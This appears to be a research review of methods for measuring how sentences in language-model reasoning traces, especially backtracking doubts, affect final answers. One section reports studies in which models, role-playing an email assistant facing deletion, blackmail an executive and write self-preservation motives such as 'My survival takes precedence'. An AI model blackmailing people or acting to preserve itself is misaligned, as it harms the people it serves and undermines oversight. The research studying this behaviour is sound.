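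The same problem would arise in a drug trial that compared everyone who received the drug with only those members of the placebo group who never sought other treatment. Those people may be healthier than the rest, or too ill to look for treatment, and either way they don't represent the whole group. Similarly, the 40 rollouts may be ones in which the model went straight from 59 to its final answer, or took a route that made the faulty product hard to notice. Many of them might have gone wrong even with the original sentence in place, but the experimenter has removed no corresponding rollouts from the other batch. The bias could also run the other way. If some rollouts contained no further doubt because the model had silently started using 84, the selected group would do better than the rest.

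We don't know what the other 60 rollouts would have done if the model had been unable to correct itself. If 7.5% of them would also have ended correctly, 1.24 would be the right figure. If 18 of the 60 would have reached 69 by some other route, 21 of the 100 would be correct, and the divergence would be about 0.80.

Repeated removal can supply that information. Whenever the doubt returns, the experimenter cuts the trace at its first reappearance, draws a new sentence there, and continues to the end of the rollout. The experimenter accepts or rejects each replacement based only on its own wording, regardless of what follows, so all of the original 100 stay in the comparison. The result is a proper causal effect of preventing the model from voicing this doubt anywhere in the rest of the trace.

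Macar and colleagues' procedure comes close to this because it takes the rollouts for Counterfactual++ from the resilience analysis. But their algorithm cuts at the most similar sentence, which need not be the first similar one, and it stops after a set number of rounds. The score then excludes any rollout that still contains the content. When an idea is more persistent, more rollouts are likely to be excluded, and those that remain resemble the original batch less.

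The basic score of 0.30 does not have this problem, but it measures only the effect of voicing the doubt at this point, when the model can still voice it later. For a sentence with a high resilience score, that effect can be small even if the model would hardly ever succeed without voicing a similar doubt at some point.

### Too few replacements, and the wrong ones

If the prefix almost always leads to "Wait", nearly every replacement is another version of the same sentence, and the filter removes it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten usable replacements, and Du and colleagues raise the same objection. In the pens example, the 35-point difference between 80% and 45% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 100 rollouts in each batch. If only ten replacements remained, the margin would be about 32 points, and the true effect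 could be anywhere from about 3 to 67 points.

On the relay account, a stronger internal state of doubt makes the model write "Wait" more often, so it is harder to observe what happens when the model doesn't write it.

Drawing more candidates helps, and it need not take much compute. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, a sentence averages about 29 tokens and a whole trace about 4,200. An experimenter could therefore draw 1,000 candidate sentences using about as many tokens as seven traces, and have the model finish only the usable ones. But a sentence that the model writes once in a thousand tries is hardly a typical alternative. If the model never writes anything but "Wait", there is no on-policy replacement to test, and the experimenter would have to write one, which brings the problems of off-policy text.

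The embedding filter also makes errors, because embeddings reflect a sentence's topic and wording more reliably than its logic. "The multiplication is right" and "The multiplication is not right" share nearly all their words, so their similarity may well exceed 0.8, and the filter would then treat one as a restatement of the other. The same could happen with "I made a mistake in the multiplication" and "I made a mistake in the subtraction", which differ only in where they place the mistake. The filter would then discard some of the most informative replacements for a study of backtracking.

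The filter can also keep replacements that it should discard. "Hmm, 74 looks off" expresses much the same doubt as "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication" but shares few words with it. If the filter counts it as different, the batch that is meant to exclude the doubt will contain it, and the measured effect will shrink. The resilience algorithm has the same weakness, because it can miss a doubt that returns in new words. It would then count those rollouts as free of the doubt, and the resilience score would be too low.

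A median threshold also classes about half of all replacements in a dataset as different, regardless of how much their meaning has changed. If the model nearly always rewrites the same thought, most of the "different" half would be loose paraphrases. A language model could instead judge whether each replacement expresses a doubt, and about what. This would fit the question better, but the judge's errors would then affect the results.

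### Noise, direction and cost

Two batches of 100 rollouts will rarely give identical results, even if the sentence has no effect. Since the KL divergence is never negative, these chance differences push it above zero. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, noise alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01 for batches of 100, and about 0.055 if one batch has shrunk to ten. More possible answers raise these figures. If an answer turns up without the sentence but never with it, the divergence can become infinite unless the researcher adds a small count to every answer.

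Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how quickly the noise falls as the number of continuations grows. They resampled traces from two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations for each option at each position. The noise fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many. The distribution of answers seemed to jump from one position to the next when there were few continuations, but most of the jumps disappeared with hundreds, leaving long stable stretches separated by a few sharp changes.

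A single score picked out from a whole trace can be misleading. Du and colleagues report that testing each step separately gives many false positives, because a trace has hundreds of steps. At the usual 5% level, a trace of 144 sentences would produce about seven apparent effects by chance. Sharing batches between neighbouring sentences adds to the problem. If the batch after sentence 12 happens to contain too many right answers, sentence 12 will look helpful and sentence 13 harmful.

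Both groups reduce the noise by combining neighbouring positions. Du and colleagues divide the trace into stretches over which the chance of reaching its final answer is roughly constant. They call a step consequential only if it falls at a boundary between stretches and there is at least a 95% probability that it changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points. The smoothing method in *Forking Fast* makes 30 continuations per position about as accurate as 90 to 100 without it, but it does slightly worse than the raw data around the largest forks. An important backtracking sentence would be such a fork, so measuring its effect precisely still requires many continuations at that point.

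The KL score also doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered accuracy. In the pens example, the sentence raised accuracy from 45% to 80% and scored 0.30. A sentence that lowered accuracy from 55% to 20% would score the same. Du and colleagues add that changes among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. For example, 80% of rollouts might be right both with and without a sentence, while 15% answer 59 and 5% answer 60 with it, and 5% answer 59 and 15% answer 60 without it. The score would be about 0.11, even though the sentence has no effect on accuracy. The difference in the share of right answers, which is 35 percentage points in the pens example, avoids both problems, and a study of backtracking should report it next to the KL score.

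Fully analyzing one trace takes roughly 30 million tokens, given 100 rollouts for each of 144 sentences and about half a trace left to write on average. The dataset for *Forking Fast* took 1.77 billion tokens. Macar and colleagues call the compute required the main limitation of resampling, and consider the method better suited to analysis after the fact than to monitoring models as they run. Testing only the backtracking sentences would take far fewer tokens, about 4 million for ten sentences with two batches of rollouts each.

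Researchers can also spread the same budget over more traces. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged, over each cluster, the change in the chance that the model would recommend an interview:

effect = average of [ p(yes | trace up to and including the sentence) − p(yes | trace up to just before it) ]

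A single rollout gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, but the average over a large cluster can be precise, and it covers many prefixes. The formula gives a signed effect because the decision is either yes or no. It doesn't filter out replacements that are similar to the original sentence, so it understates the effect of sentences the model would have written anyway. With such a filter, the same design could estimate the average effect of a type of backtracking sentence across many problems, which a few intensively resampled traces cannot do.

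## What resampling found about backtracking sentences

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to find which kinds of sentence matter most in a reasoning trace. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training an existing 14-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's output. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and picked ten hard ones that it solved only some of the time. They then analyzed 20 traces, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer for each problem.

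OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Active computation, meaning algebra and arithmetic, was the largest at 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval at 20.1%, plan generation at 15.5% and uncertainty management at 14.0%. Uncertainty management includes backtracking sentences, and the researchers give "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" as an example. Sentences that verify an earlier step belong to a separate category, self-checking.

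### Doubts and plans scored higher than calculations

On average, sentences that made plans or managed uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that retrieved facts or did computation. This means that replacing a planning or uncertainty-management sentence with a different one changed the final answers more.

When the researchers used forced answers instead, the ranking changed and computation sentences scored highest. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer at once, repeated this 100 times, and measured how far the answers shifted from one sentence to the next.

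The pens example suggests why the two measures disagree. If the model is forced to answer right after "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication", it will probably still answer 59, because 84 isn't in the text yet. Forced answers change only once the model has written "7 × 12 = 84". In resampling, the model is free to continue after the doubt, and it will usually redo the multiplication. Its final answers therefore change as soon as the doubt appears, because the doubt already makes the correction likely, and writing the new product changes them little further.

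Some sentences in the uncertainty class evidently drive later reasoning. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the ranking. Noise raises the KL score when few replacements pass the similarity filter, and calculations had a smaller share of usable replacements than doubts did, so noise would have raised the scores of calculations more.

A more serious concern is that sentences near the start of a trace have more reasoning left to influence, so position may explain part of the difference in importance between categories. Problem setup comes about a tenth of the way in, on average, and had moderately high importance. Self-checks tend to come in the second half and scored lower, and final answers scored lowest.

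The result also covers only doubts that appeared before the model's answer had settled. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly separates a "rethink" wait, which comes before the probability of the answer jumps, from a "recall" wait, which comes after the jump and usually introduces a double-check or a summary. Much of the reflection described in the section on observation came after the first candidate answer and mostly repeated it. An average over every "wait" in a trace would presumably be lower than the one Bogdan and colleagues report.

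The uncertainty category is broad, and GPT-4o's instructions also put proposals for alternative plans in it. It includes "Hmm, let's see", but "Wait, let me check my calculations again" was classed as self-checking. The 20 traces cover only ten problems and contain roughly 400 uncertainty sentences, of which an unknown fraction announce an actual error. Because the model usually replaced one uncertainty sentence with another, a high score may mean only that different expressions of doubt lead to different continuations.

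Bogdan and colleagues say they did not formally examine the role of error correction. They summarize their results by saying that the most important sentences are typically planning or backtracking sentences, but their categories are too broad to support a claim that specific.

When the experiment was repeated with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plans and uncertainty management again scored higher than computation and fact retrieval. The replication used the same ten problems, and DeepSeek trained both models on output from the same teacher, so they probably picked up similar backtracking habits. The replication rules out a quirk of one network, but it provides little evidence about reasoning models trained in other ways.

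### A correction that began before the diagnosis

The researchers' main case study is the base-16 problem from the first section. The model first answers 20, but the right answer is 19. The transcript shows where each part of the correction occurs.

| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 8 | Five digits at four bits each make 20 bits |
| 9–11 | "Wait, is that always the case?" It thinks so, and repeats 20 |
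| 12 | It should check, by converting the number or looking for a leading zero |
| 13 | Alternatively, it could calculate the decimal value |
| 14–33 | The decimal value is 419,430 |
| 34–41 | That lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the answer is 19 bits |
| 42–45 | This conflicts with 20, so there must be a mistake somewhere |
| 46–63 | Perhaps the decimal conversion was wrong; it redoes the work and gets 19 again |
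| 64–66 | The two answers still differ, perhaps because leading zeros don't count |
| 67–73 | It goes back and forth between 20 and 19 |

The share of rollouts that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. But the accuracy of forced answers was still zero at sentence 13, because the model had not yet calculated anything that pointed to 19.

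Two sentences containing "wait" come before the turn. The doubt in sentence 9 had no visible benefit, because the model answered its own question with the same wrong result. Sentence 12 mentions a possible leading zero, the actual source of the error, 54 sentences before the model uses leading zeros to explain anything, but accuracy was still low after it.

Bogdan and colleagues print five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. One pursues the leading-zero idea by writing the first digit as 0110, and that rollout reached a wrong answer. Another switches to decimal, as the original did, and its rollout reached the correct answer. These are single rollouts, so they can only illustrate the point, but they fit the wider pattern. It helped to choose a method that would produce 19 whether or not the model had understood its mistake.

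Sentence 12 may still have affected the later reasoning. Every replacement for sentence 13 followed a prefix that included sentence 12, so we can't tell from this comparison how often the model would have changed method without it. The fall in accuracy up to that point doesn't settle the question either, because it reflects a comparison between sentence 12 and whatever else the model might have written there, which could often have been a similar doubt. The model would have answered 20 if it had stopped at sentence 11, so something had to keep the trace going. Testing whether it had to be a doubt would require the doubt-free replacements and repeated removal described in the previous section.

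GPT-4o classed sentence 13, the turning point, as a plan, but the sentence begins with "Alternatively", and the instructions listed alternative plans under uncertainty management. The sentence drops one method for another, so it could reasonably count as backtracking, but it contains no diagnosis under either label.

In sentence 45, the model explicitly writes that it made an error, four sentences after it had reached the right answer. Sentence 47 attributes the error to the decimal conversion, which was correct. This wrong diagnosis led to a recalculation that confirmed the answer, 19. The correct diagnosis doesn't appear until sentence 66, so it can't have caused the change of method at sentence 13.

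The diagnosis may still have affected whether the model stayed with 19. After sentence 66, the model wrote again that five digits make 20 bits and asked which answer was correct. Sentence 73 was the first sentence after which every later rollout ended correctly. A diagnosis that follows a correction can help the model keep it, and a bad diagnosis could presumably lead the model to abandon it.

### Doubts that prompt checks without fixing the answer

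In another trace, a doubt clearly affected later text. The trace comes from the problem in the previous section, which asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. At sentence 63, the model had counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It then wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference."

Bogdan and colleagues estimate that this sentence raised the probability of the next one, a decision to go through each step again, by 0.32. It also raised the probability of four later sentences by about 0.25 each, all of which express doubt or check something. One of the four, another "Wait" sentence, proposed rechecking the 4s in the hundreds place and raised the probability of the following check by 0.43.

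The trace still ended with a wrong answer, one of ten that did. The correct difference is 90. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49. It doubted its result because the difference seemed too large, when the correct difference is even larger. It also rechecked the hundreds place, where its count was already right. In the terms of the first section, the doubt had influence but wasn't useful, and its stated reason was false.

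The same data give a rough idea of how much of the later checking depended on the doubt. Sentence 63, which states the difference of 89, raised the probability of the doubt by 0.24 and the probability of the decision to go through each step again by 0.17. If sentence 63 had affected that decision only by way of the doubt, its effect should have been about

0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.08

which is less than half of 0.17. For the other four sentences, the same calculation predicts about 0.06, and the measured effects range from 0.16 to 0.28. More than half of the influence of the number 89 on later checking therefore seems to have bypassed this particular doubt.

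The estimate is crude because it assumes the doubt has the same effect in every rollout and counts a doubt expressed in different words as a bypass. It also comes from a single trace that the researchers chose as an illustration. Still, it looks like the "full connection" from the first section, with both causal paths open.

### Evidence from attention

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on earlier text. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and passes information forward in proportion to that weight. The researchers averaged these weights over pairs of sentences at least four apart. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, focused heavily on a few earlier sentences. The same heads tended to do this across different problems (a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data).

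Receiver heads attended most to plans, uncertainty management and self-checks, and little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family and also found that many of the high-scoring sentences were plans or self-reflection.

Attention can't establish that these sentences caused anything, because an attention head may attend to a sentence without changing the output. Within a trace, the attention a sentence received was only weakly correlated with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Self-checks, for example, received a lot of attention but had fairly low counterfactual importance. Position also distorts the attention scores, because later sentences compete with more text for attention but are closer to the sentences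 that follow them.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by switching them off and running the model on 32 problems, where its normal accuracy was 64.1%. Switching off 128 of the model's 1,920 heads made no significant difference, whichever heads they chose. With 512 heads off, accuracy fell to 27.7% if they were the strongest receiver heads and to 37.3% if they were mostly other heads from the same layers. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but switching off over a quarter of all heads damaged the model badly either way. The test also didn't separate the heads' use of backtracking sentences from their use of plans or anything else.

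The attention-blocking test from the previous section is more targeted. In the base-16 trace, it shows direct links from sentence 12 to the discrepancy at sentence 43 and the explanation at sentence 66. Bogdan and colleagues tentatively interpret this pattern as a circuit for self-correction, in which two conflicting conclusions lead the model to look for a resolution.

The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 may exist simply because both mention leading zeros, since blocking access to the earlier mention would make the later one harder to predict. The diagnosis at sentence 66 may therefore have reused an idea from sentence 12. If so, the model had the right explanation available throughout the correction but did not apply it.

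Across all 20 traces, this map had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the sentence-to-sentence effects from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also counts indirect effects, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation it never met in training. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* adds that the measure captures a change in all the token probabilities at a sentence's position, not specifically the effect on the sentence the model wrote.

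Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, blocks attention even more selectively. The method takes a single trace and finds eight pivots, which are positions where the model is unsure of the next token and its predictions are shifting. At each pivot, Chang blocks attention from that one position to an earlier chunk of 16 tokens. The score for chunk i is

DRTC(i) = Σ uₖ × wₖᵢ × δₖᵢ, summed over the pivots k

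δₖᵢ measures how far access to the chunk moves the model's log-probabilities at the pivot in the trace's overall direction, from the first pivot to the last. The weight uₖ is larger at pivots where the model is less certain, and wₖᵢ is larger when blocking the chunk weakens the model's preference for the token it had favoured there. The score is positive if the chunk pushed the model along the path it followed and negative if it pushed the other way.

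Chang tested four small reasoning models on 24 examples from Bogdan and colleagues' data. The top 5% of chunks accounted for roughly 23% to 28% of total influence. These chunks typically set a strategy or a key constraint. Chunks with negative scores were often opening remarks or detours that the model later revised.

In the case studies, some expressions of doubt had positive scores and others had negative ones. In a problem about the roots of a polynomial, a chunk containing "But wait, maybe some of these" scored +1.44, the third-largest score in a trace that ended correctly. In a problem about repeatedly applying a function, a chunk that hesitates between approaches scored −3.58, the largest in its trace. Chang reads this chunk as uncertain replanning that worked against the eventual solution.

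I would not rest much on these examples, and neither

 does Chang treat them as evidence about what makes an answer correct. In the same function problem, the model's opening, "Okay, let's try to solve this problem", scored −2.70. Two nearly identical openings from another model scored −1.99 on one problem and +2.22 on another. If stock phrases can get large scores of either sign, the score of a single "But wait" means little. The chunks also cut across sentences, so the one with "But wait" contains part of a calculation as well. And the rankings depend on the settings. Using four pivots in place of eight gave a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.34 with the original.

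DRTC also answers a narrower question than resampling. It keeps the text fixed, so it can show that a doubt affected the model's predictions at a few positions, but not whether the model would have changed course without that doubt. Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling to future work.

### Stated reasons that don't affect the decision

A backtracking sentence often gives a reason for changing course. Macar and colleagues tested whether stated reasons matter in the blackmail role-play from the first section. The model acts as a company's email assistant and reads emails showing that an executive plans to delete it that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 blackmail traces from each of four models and resampled each sentence 100 times.

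The easiest sentences to remove were those stating a self-preservation motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Their content stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing it hardly changed the models' decisions. Plans to use the affair as leverage took more rounds to remove and had larger effects on decisions.

That contrast appears only in the Counterfactual++ scores, since all the categories scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance. The selection bias in Counterfactual++ should be smaller for content that disappears quickly, because the selection discards fewer rollouts. So the near-zero effect of self-preservation sentences is more trustworthy than the large effect of plans. Macar and colleagues also found that the blackmail rate barely changed when they inserted self-preservation sentences into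 traces, a test that doesn't involve this selection.

The researchers suggest that these sentences are rationalizations after the fact, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that writing the sentence doesn't change the decision. The emails about the deletion stay in the prompt, so removing the sentence doesn't remove anything the model computes from them. A motive of self-preservation could in principle drive both the sentence and the blackmail, as in the common-cause account. The researchers call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive.

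A stated diagnosis in mathematics could have just as little effect on later reasoning, but the analogy is loose because "I made a mistake in the multiplication" indicates where to look, while "My survival takes precedence" adds no fact that the model could use.

### Fewer doubts when the prompt contains a hint

Macar and colleagues also studied how a hint changes reasoning. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, with or without a remark that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

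Information in the prompt can therefore change how often the model expresses doubt. This fits both the common-cause and the relay accounts. The missing doubts may have made the wrong answer more likely, or the hint may have separately made the model favour that answer and write "Wait" less often. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by resampling the hinted traces until the model writes a doubt, then measuring how often it abandons the hinted answer.

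The researchers did test the effect of the hinted reasoning as a whole. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted part grew. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The bias was slight enough that the model didn't immediately backtrack from it, even with no hint in the prompt.

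This is very different from the base-16 trace, where one sentence changed the outcome. If a hint works partly by preventing many small doubts that would each have shifted the answer a little, resampling one sentence at a time would give each one a low score, even if together they decided the answer.

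## Editing the text: altered steps, inserted doubts and planted errors

Resampling can only compare sentences that the model writes by itself. An experimenter who edits the trace directly can alter a number, insert a doubt where the model expressed none, or plant an error and see whether the model corrects it. Editing can also take far less compute, because some of these tests need one forced answer per edit instead of hundreds of rollouts. But a model may respond to edited text differently from how it responds to its own.

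### Altering the numbers in a step

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests each sentence of a trace by adding a random offset between −3 and 3 to its numbers, cutting the trace there, and appending "The final result is" to force an answer. If the model uses the sentence to work out its answer, altering the numbers should make the model less likely to give the full trace's answer.

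A check can fail this test even if the model uses it. When the earlier steps already contain the right answer, altering a check that confirms it may change nothing, because the earlier steps are enough on their own. Zhao and colleagues therefore run the test twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with their numbers altered as well. Let y* be the final answer of the full trace, C the earlier steps and s the step under test, with a prime for an altered version:

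effect with intact context = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

effect with altered context = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × ( |effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context| )

Suppose a model solves the pens problem correctly and then writes, "Let me check: 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69." The invented figures below give the chance that it answers 69.

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
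|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Earlier steps altered | 70% | 2% | 68 points |

The score is (0.03 + 0.68) / 2, or about 0.36. If the model ignored the check, the bottom row might be 3% and 2%, and the score would be 0.02. The test with intact context gives 3 points in both cases, so it can't show whether the model uses the check.

A large share of steps scored low in many recent models, including nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. They also report that only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7 when a small DeepSeek-R1 model worked on AIME problems. We can learn little about checks from that figure, because a check that matters only as a backup has no effect when the context is intact, so its score can't exceed 0.5.

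Some of the low-scoring steps look like typical self-correction. In a geometry trace, the model found a length of 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same expression to more decimal places. It got 4.14 again, and every step of the check scored below 0.005. In other traces, the researchers altered the steps before a correct check, and the model gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps, even though the right answer appeared below them.

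The model could have used the checks it ignored. The researchers took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations of the ignored checks. When they did this at the best layer, the model gave the right answer in about 51% of the cases it had been getting wrong.

These results concern the calculation inside a check. The score is a weak test of a sentence such as "Wait, that is wrong", which has no numbers to alter. Zhao and colleagues delete such sentences instead, but they still make the model answer at once, so they miss any effect a doubt has by prompting a recalculation (see the previous section). Such a sentence could score close to zero even if, in a free continuation, it always led the model to redo the multiplication.

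Low scores for calculations are ambiguous too. Both tests leave the question intact, so a model that can do the calculation without written steps may get the answer from the question. It may also treat an altered number as an error and disregard it. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to older experiments, which planted an error and let the model continue. If the answer didn't change, the model might have ignored the step or read and corrected it. Forcing an answer prevents the model from writing a correction, but it may still correct the error without writing anything.

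### Inserting a doubt

The trigger account from the first section requires that written doubt can cause a revision by itself. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this with four open instruction-following models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. After each step of a mathematics problem, the models had to give percentage confidence ratings for that step and for the solution so far.

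Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. Theron then set both percentages at that step to either 10% or 95% and let each tested model continue. The models recovered more often with 10% than with 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. The two prefixes differed only in the percentages, so the written doubt must have caused the extra recoveries.

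The models would rarely have expressed that doubt themselves. Their average stated confidence at the first mistake was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, which reacted most, confidence in the solution fell by 10 points or more at only 8.7% of mistakes. The doubt came from the experimenter and still produced revisions, as the trigger account says it could. (An unexpressed internal signal may have helped the models find the mistake once they had a reason to look.)

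The same doubt did harm when it followed a correct step, lowering the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. If a doubt adds g points at a mistake and costs h points at a correct step, it helps on balance only when the share of doubts that fall on mistakes is above

h / (g + h)

If a doubt gains 10 points when it follows a real mistake and loses 20 when it follows a correct step, for example, two-thirds of the doubts would have to follow real mistakes for the model to break even. A model that writes "wait" indiscriminately could therefore respond strongly to its own doubts and do worse because of them.

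### Does it matter who wrote the sentence?

A confidence of 10% is off-policy for these models, meaning they would not plausibly write it at that point. Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in the blackmail role-play and a similar whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt, calls for a pause or ethical concerns. Most tests used the five sentence positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance, though random positions gave similar results.

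The off-policy sentences were written by hand or taken from the traces of another model or of the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many candidates at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences mostly left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing nearly unchanged. The on-policy sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

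The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 characters after it to see whether the model had changed its plan. They repeated this on problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the share of insertions followed by a change of plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
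| From the same model in another context | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones. Resampled sentences had no visible effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. But on a scale from 0 to 5 for the size of the local effect, resampled sentences averaged 3.84 and handwritten ones 3.49. So whether on-policy text has a stronger effect than handwritten text depends on the domain and the measure.

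Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than doubts about a plan do. "Let me double-check that" makes sense after almost any calculation, while a doubt about a plan has to fit the plan. In one blackmail trace, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" came straight after a fact from an email, and the model carried on as before. In another trace, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" followed a speculative idea and clearly referred to it.

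On-policy sentences may therefore work better because they are more relevant, rather than because the model would have written them. In a further test that fits this explanation, the researchers had an AI agent compose sentences with access to the probabilities the model assigned to them, and these still had weaker effects than resampled sentences.

The blackmail column also shows that a local change of plan is a poor predictor of the outcome. All four kinds of sentence changed the plan in 62% to 67% of cases, but only the resampled ones greatly changed how often the model blackmailed. A model can respond to a doubt in its next sentence and soon return to its original plan.

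A single continuation also isn't enough to establish a sentence's effect. In the researchers' examples, "However, that's speculative" appears twice after the same text. In one continuation, the model moved on to the next email as if the sentence weren't there. In the other, it dropped the idea and considered writing to the board.

This mainly limits what negative results can show about backtracking. If a handwritten "Wait, that is wrong" has no effect, a doubt the model generates itself at the same place could still have one, particularly outside mathematics. Positive results like Theron's are safer to rely on, but they apply to a situation the model seldom reaches without help.

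### Planting an error

Other experiments test whether the model raises doubts on its own. Jia and Mu took traces that had reached a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They sorted the continuations by whether the model recovered silently, corrected the error openly or ended with a wrong answer. The figures below are for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model without special training in reasoning.

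| Questions | Recovered silently | Corrected openly | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On grade-school mathematics, this model hardly ever wrote a correction and hardly ever needed one.

The split between silent and open recovery is unreliable, though, because a language model did most of the sorting and its results depended heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions on the continuations that had not ended in a wrong answer, and the share classified as silent recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators, who agreed with each other on 97.4% of a sample of 500, read most of the disputed cases as silent, so the true share of open corrections is probably lower than in the table.

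The share of wrong answers is much more robust, and it rises steeply with difficulty. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school problems and 64.5% of the time on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. The model needed a correction more often on the hard problems, and it also failed to make one more often.

Reasoning models write many more corrections. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. They rewrote 256 traces to use identical wording, in which the model adds the hundreds, then the tens, then the units. For 126 + 352, the trace would be 126 + 300 = 426, 426 + 50 = 476, 476 + 2 = 478. They planted a wrong number at one of twelve positions and let the model continue freely.

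Two annotators read 60 of the continuations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did after the error | By hand (60) | By Claude (3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried it through to a wrong total | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that cancelled it | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Carried it through, then gave the right total | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 continuations come from only five additions, so the larger set is probably the better guide to how common each response is.

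The last row is the clearest evidence that the written steps don't always produce the answer. In one example, the steps led to 601, but the model then wrote the correct sum, 901. It must have got 901 from something other than those steps, most likely the two numbers in the question.

Kang and colleagues also count the cancelling steps as rationalization, but their example is less convincing. The problem was 252 + 175, and after a planted 500 the model wrote 252 + 500 − 325. That gives the right total, but a model could find the 325 by subtracting 175 from 500, without knowing the total in advance.

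### When a correction follows the answer

The researchers are also cautious about interpreting the 73.3% of continuations with an explicit correction. GPT-OSS-20B can probably add two three-digit numbers without written steps, so it may already have computed 478 when it reaches a planted number that leads to a different total. The mismatch with 478 could then produce "Wait", and the correction would bring the text into line with that answer. This differs from the more natural reading, in which the model compares the planted number with the sum it should have been, finds an error and fixes it.

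The two processes would produce the same text. Kang and colleagues point out that a trace whose reasoning is visibly adjusted to reach an answer is evidence of rationalization, but one that looks like honest correction could come from either process.

If the model already had the right total, the common-cause account would fit well, because that total would produce both the "Wait" and the right final answer. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers never removed the "Wait" that followed a planted error. Replacing it with a neutral sentence and regenerating the rest would show whether the model still reached the right total, and how often it did so without mentioning the error.

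### How an edit can change the mechanism

In a separate test, Kang and colleagues altered a number and looked only at the next number the model produced. That number reflected the alteration 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step, and 21.1% of the time for the step that adds the tens. This might mean that the model's next number mostly doesn't depend on its partial sums.

The model does use the written partial sums. Each one appears twice in the trace, as in "= 426, 426 + 50", and when the researchers altered both copies in the same way, the next number followed the alteration every time. Editing only one copy creates a conflict that was not in the original trace, and the model then usually gets the sum from somewhere other than the edited copy.

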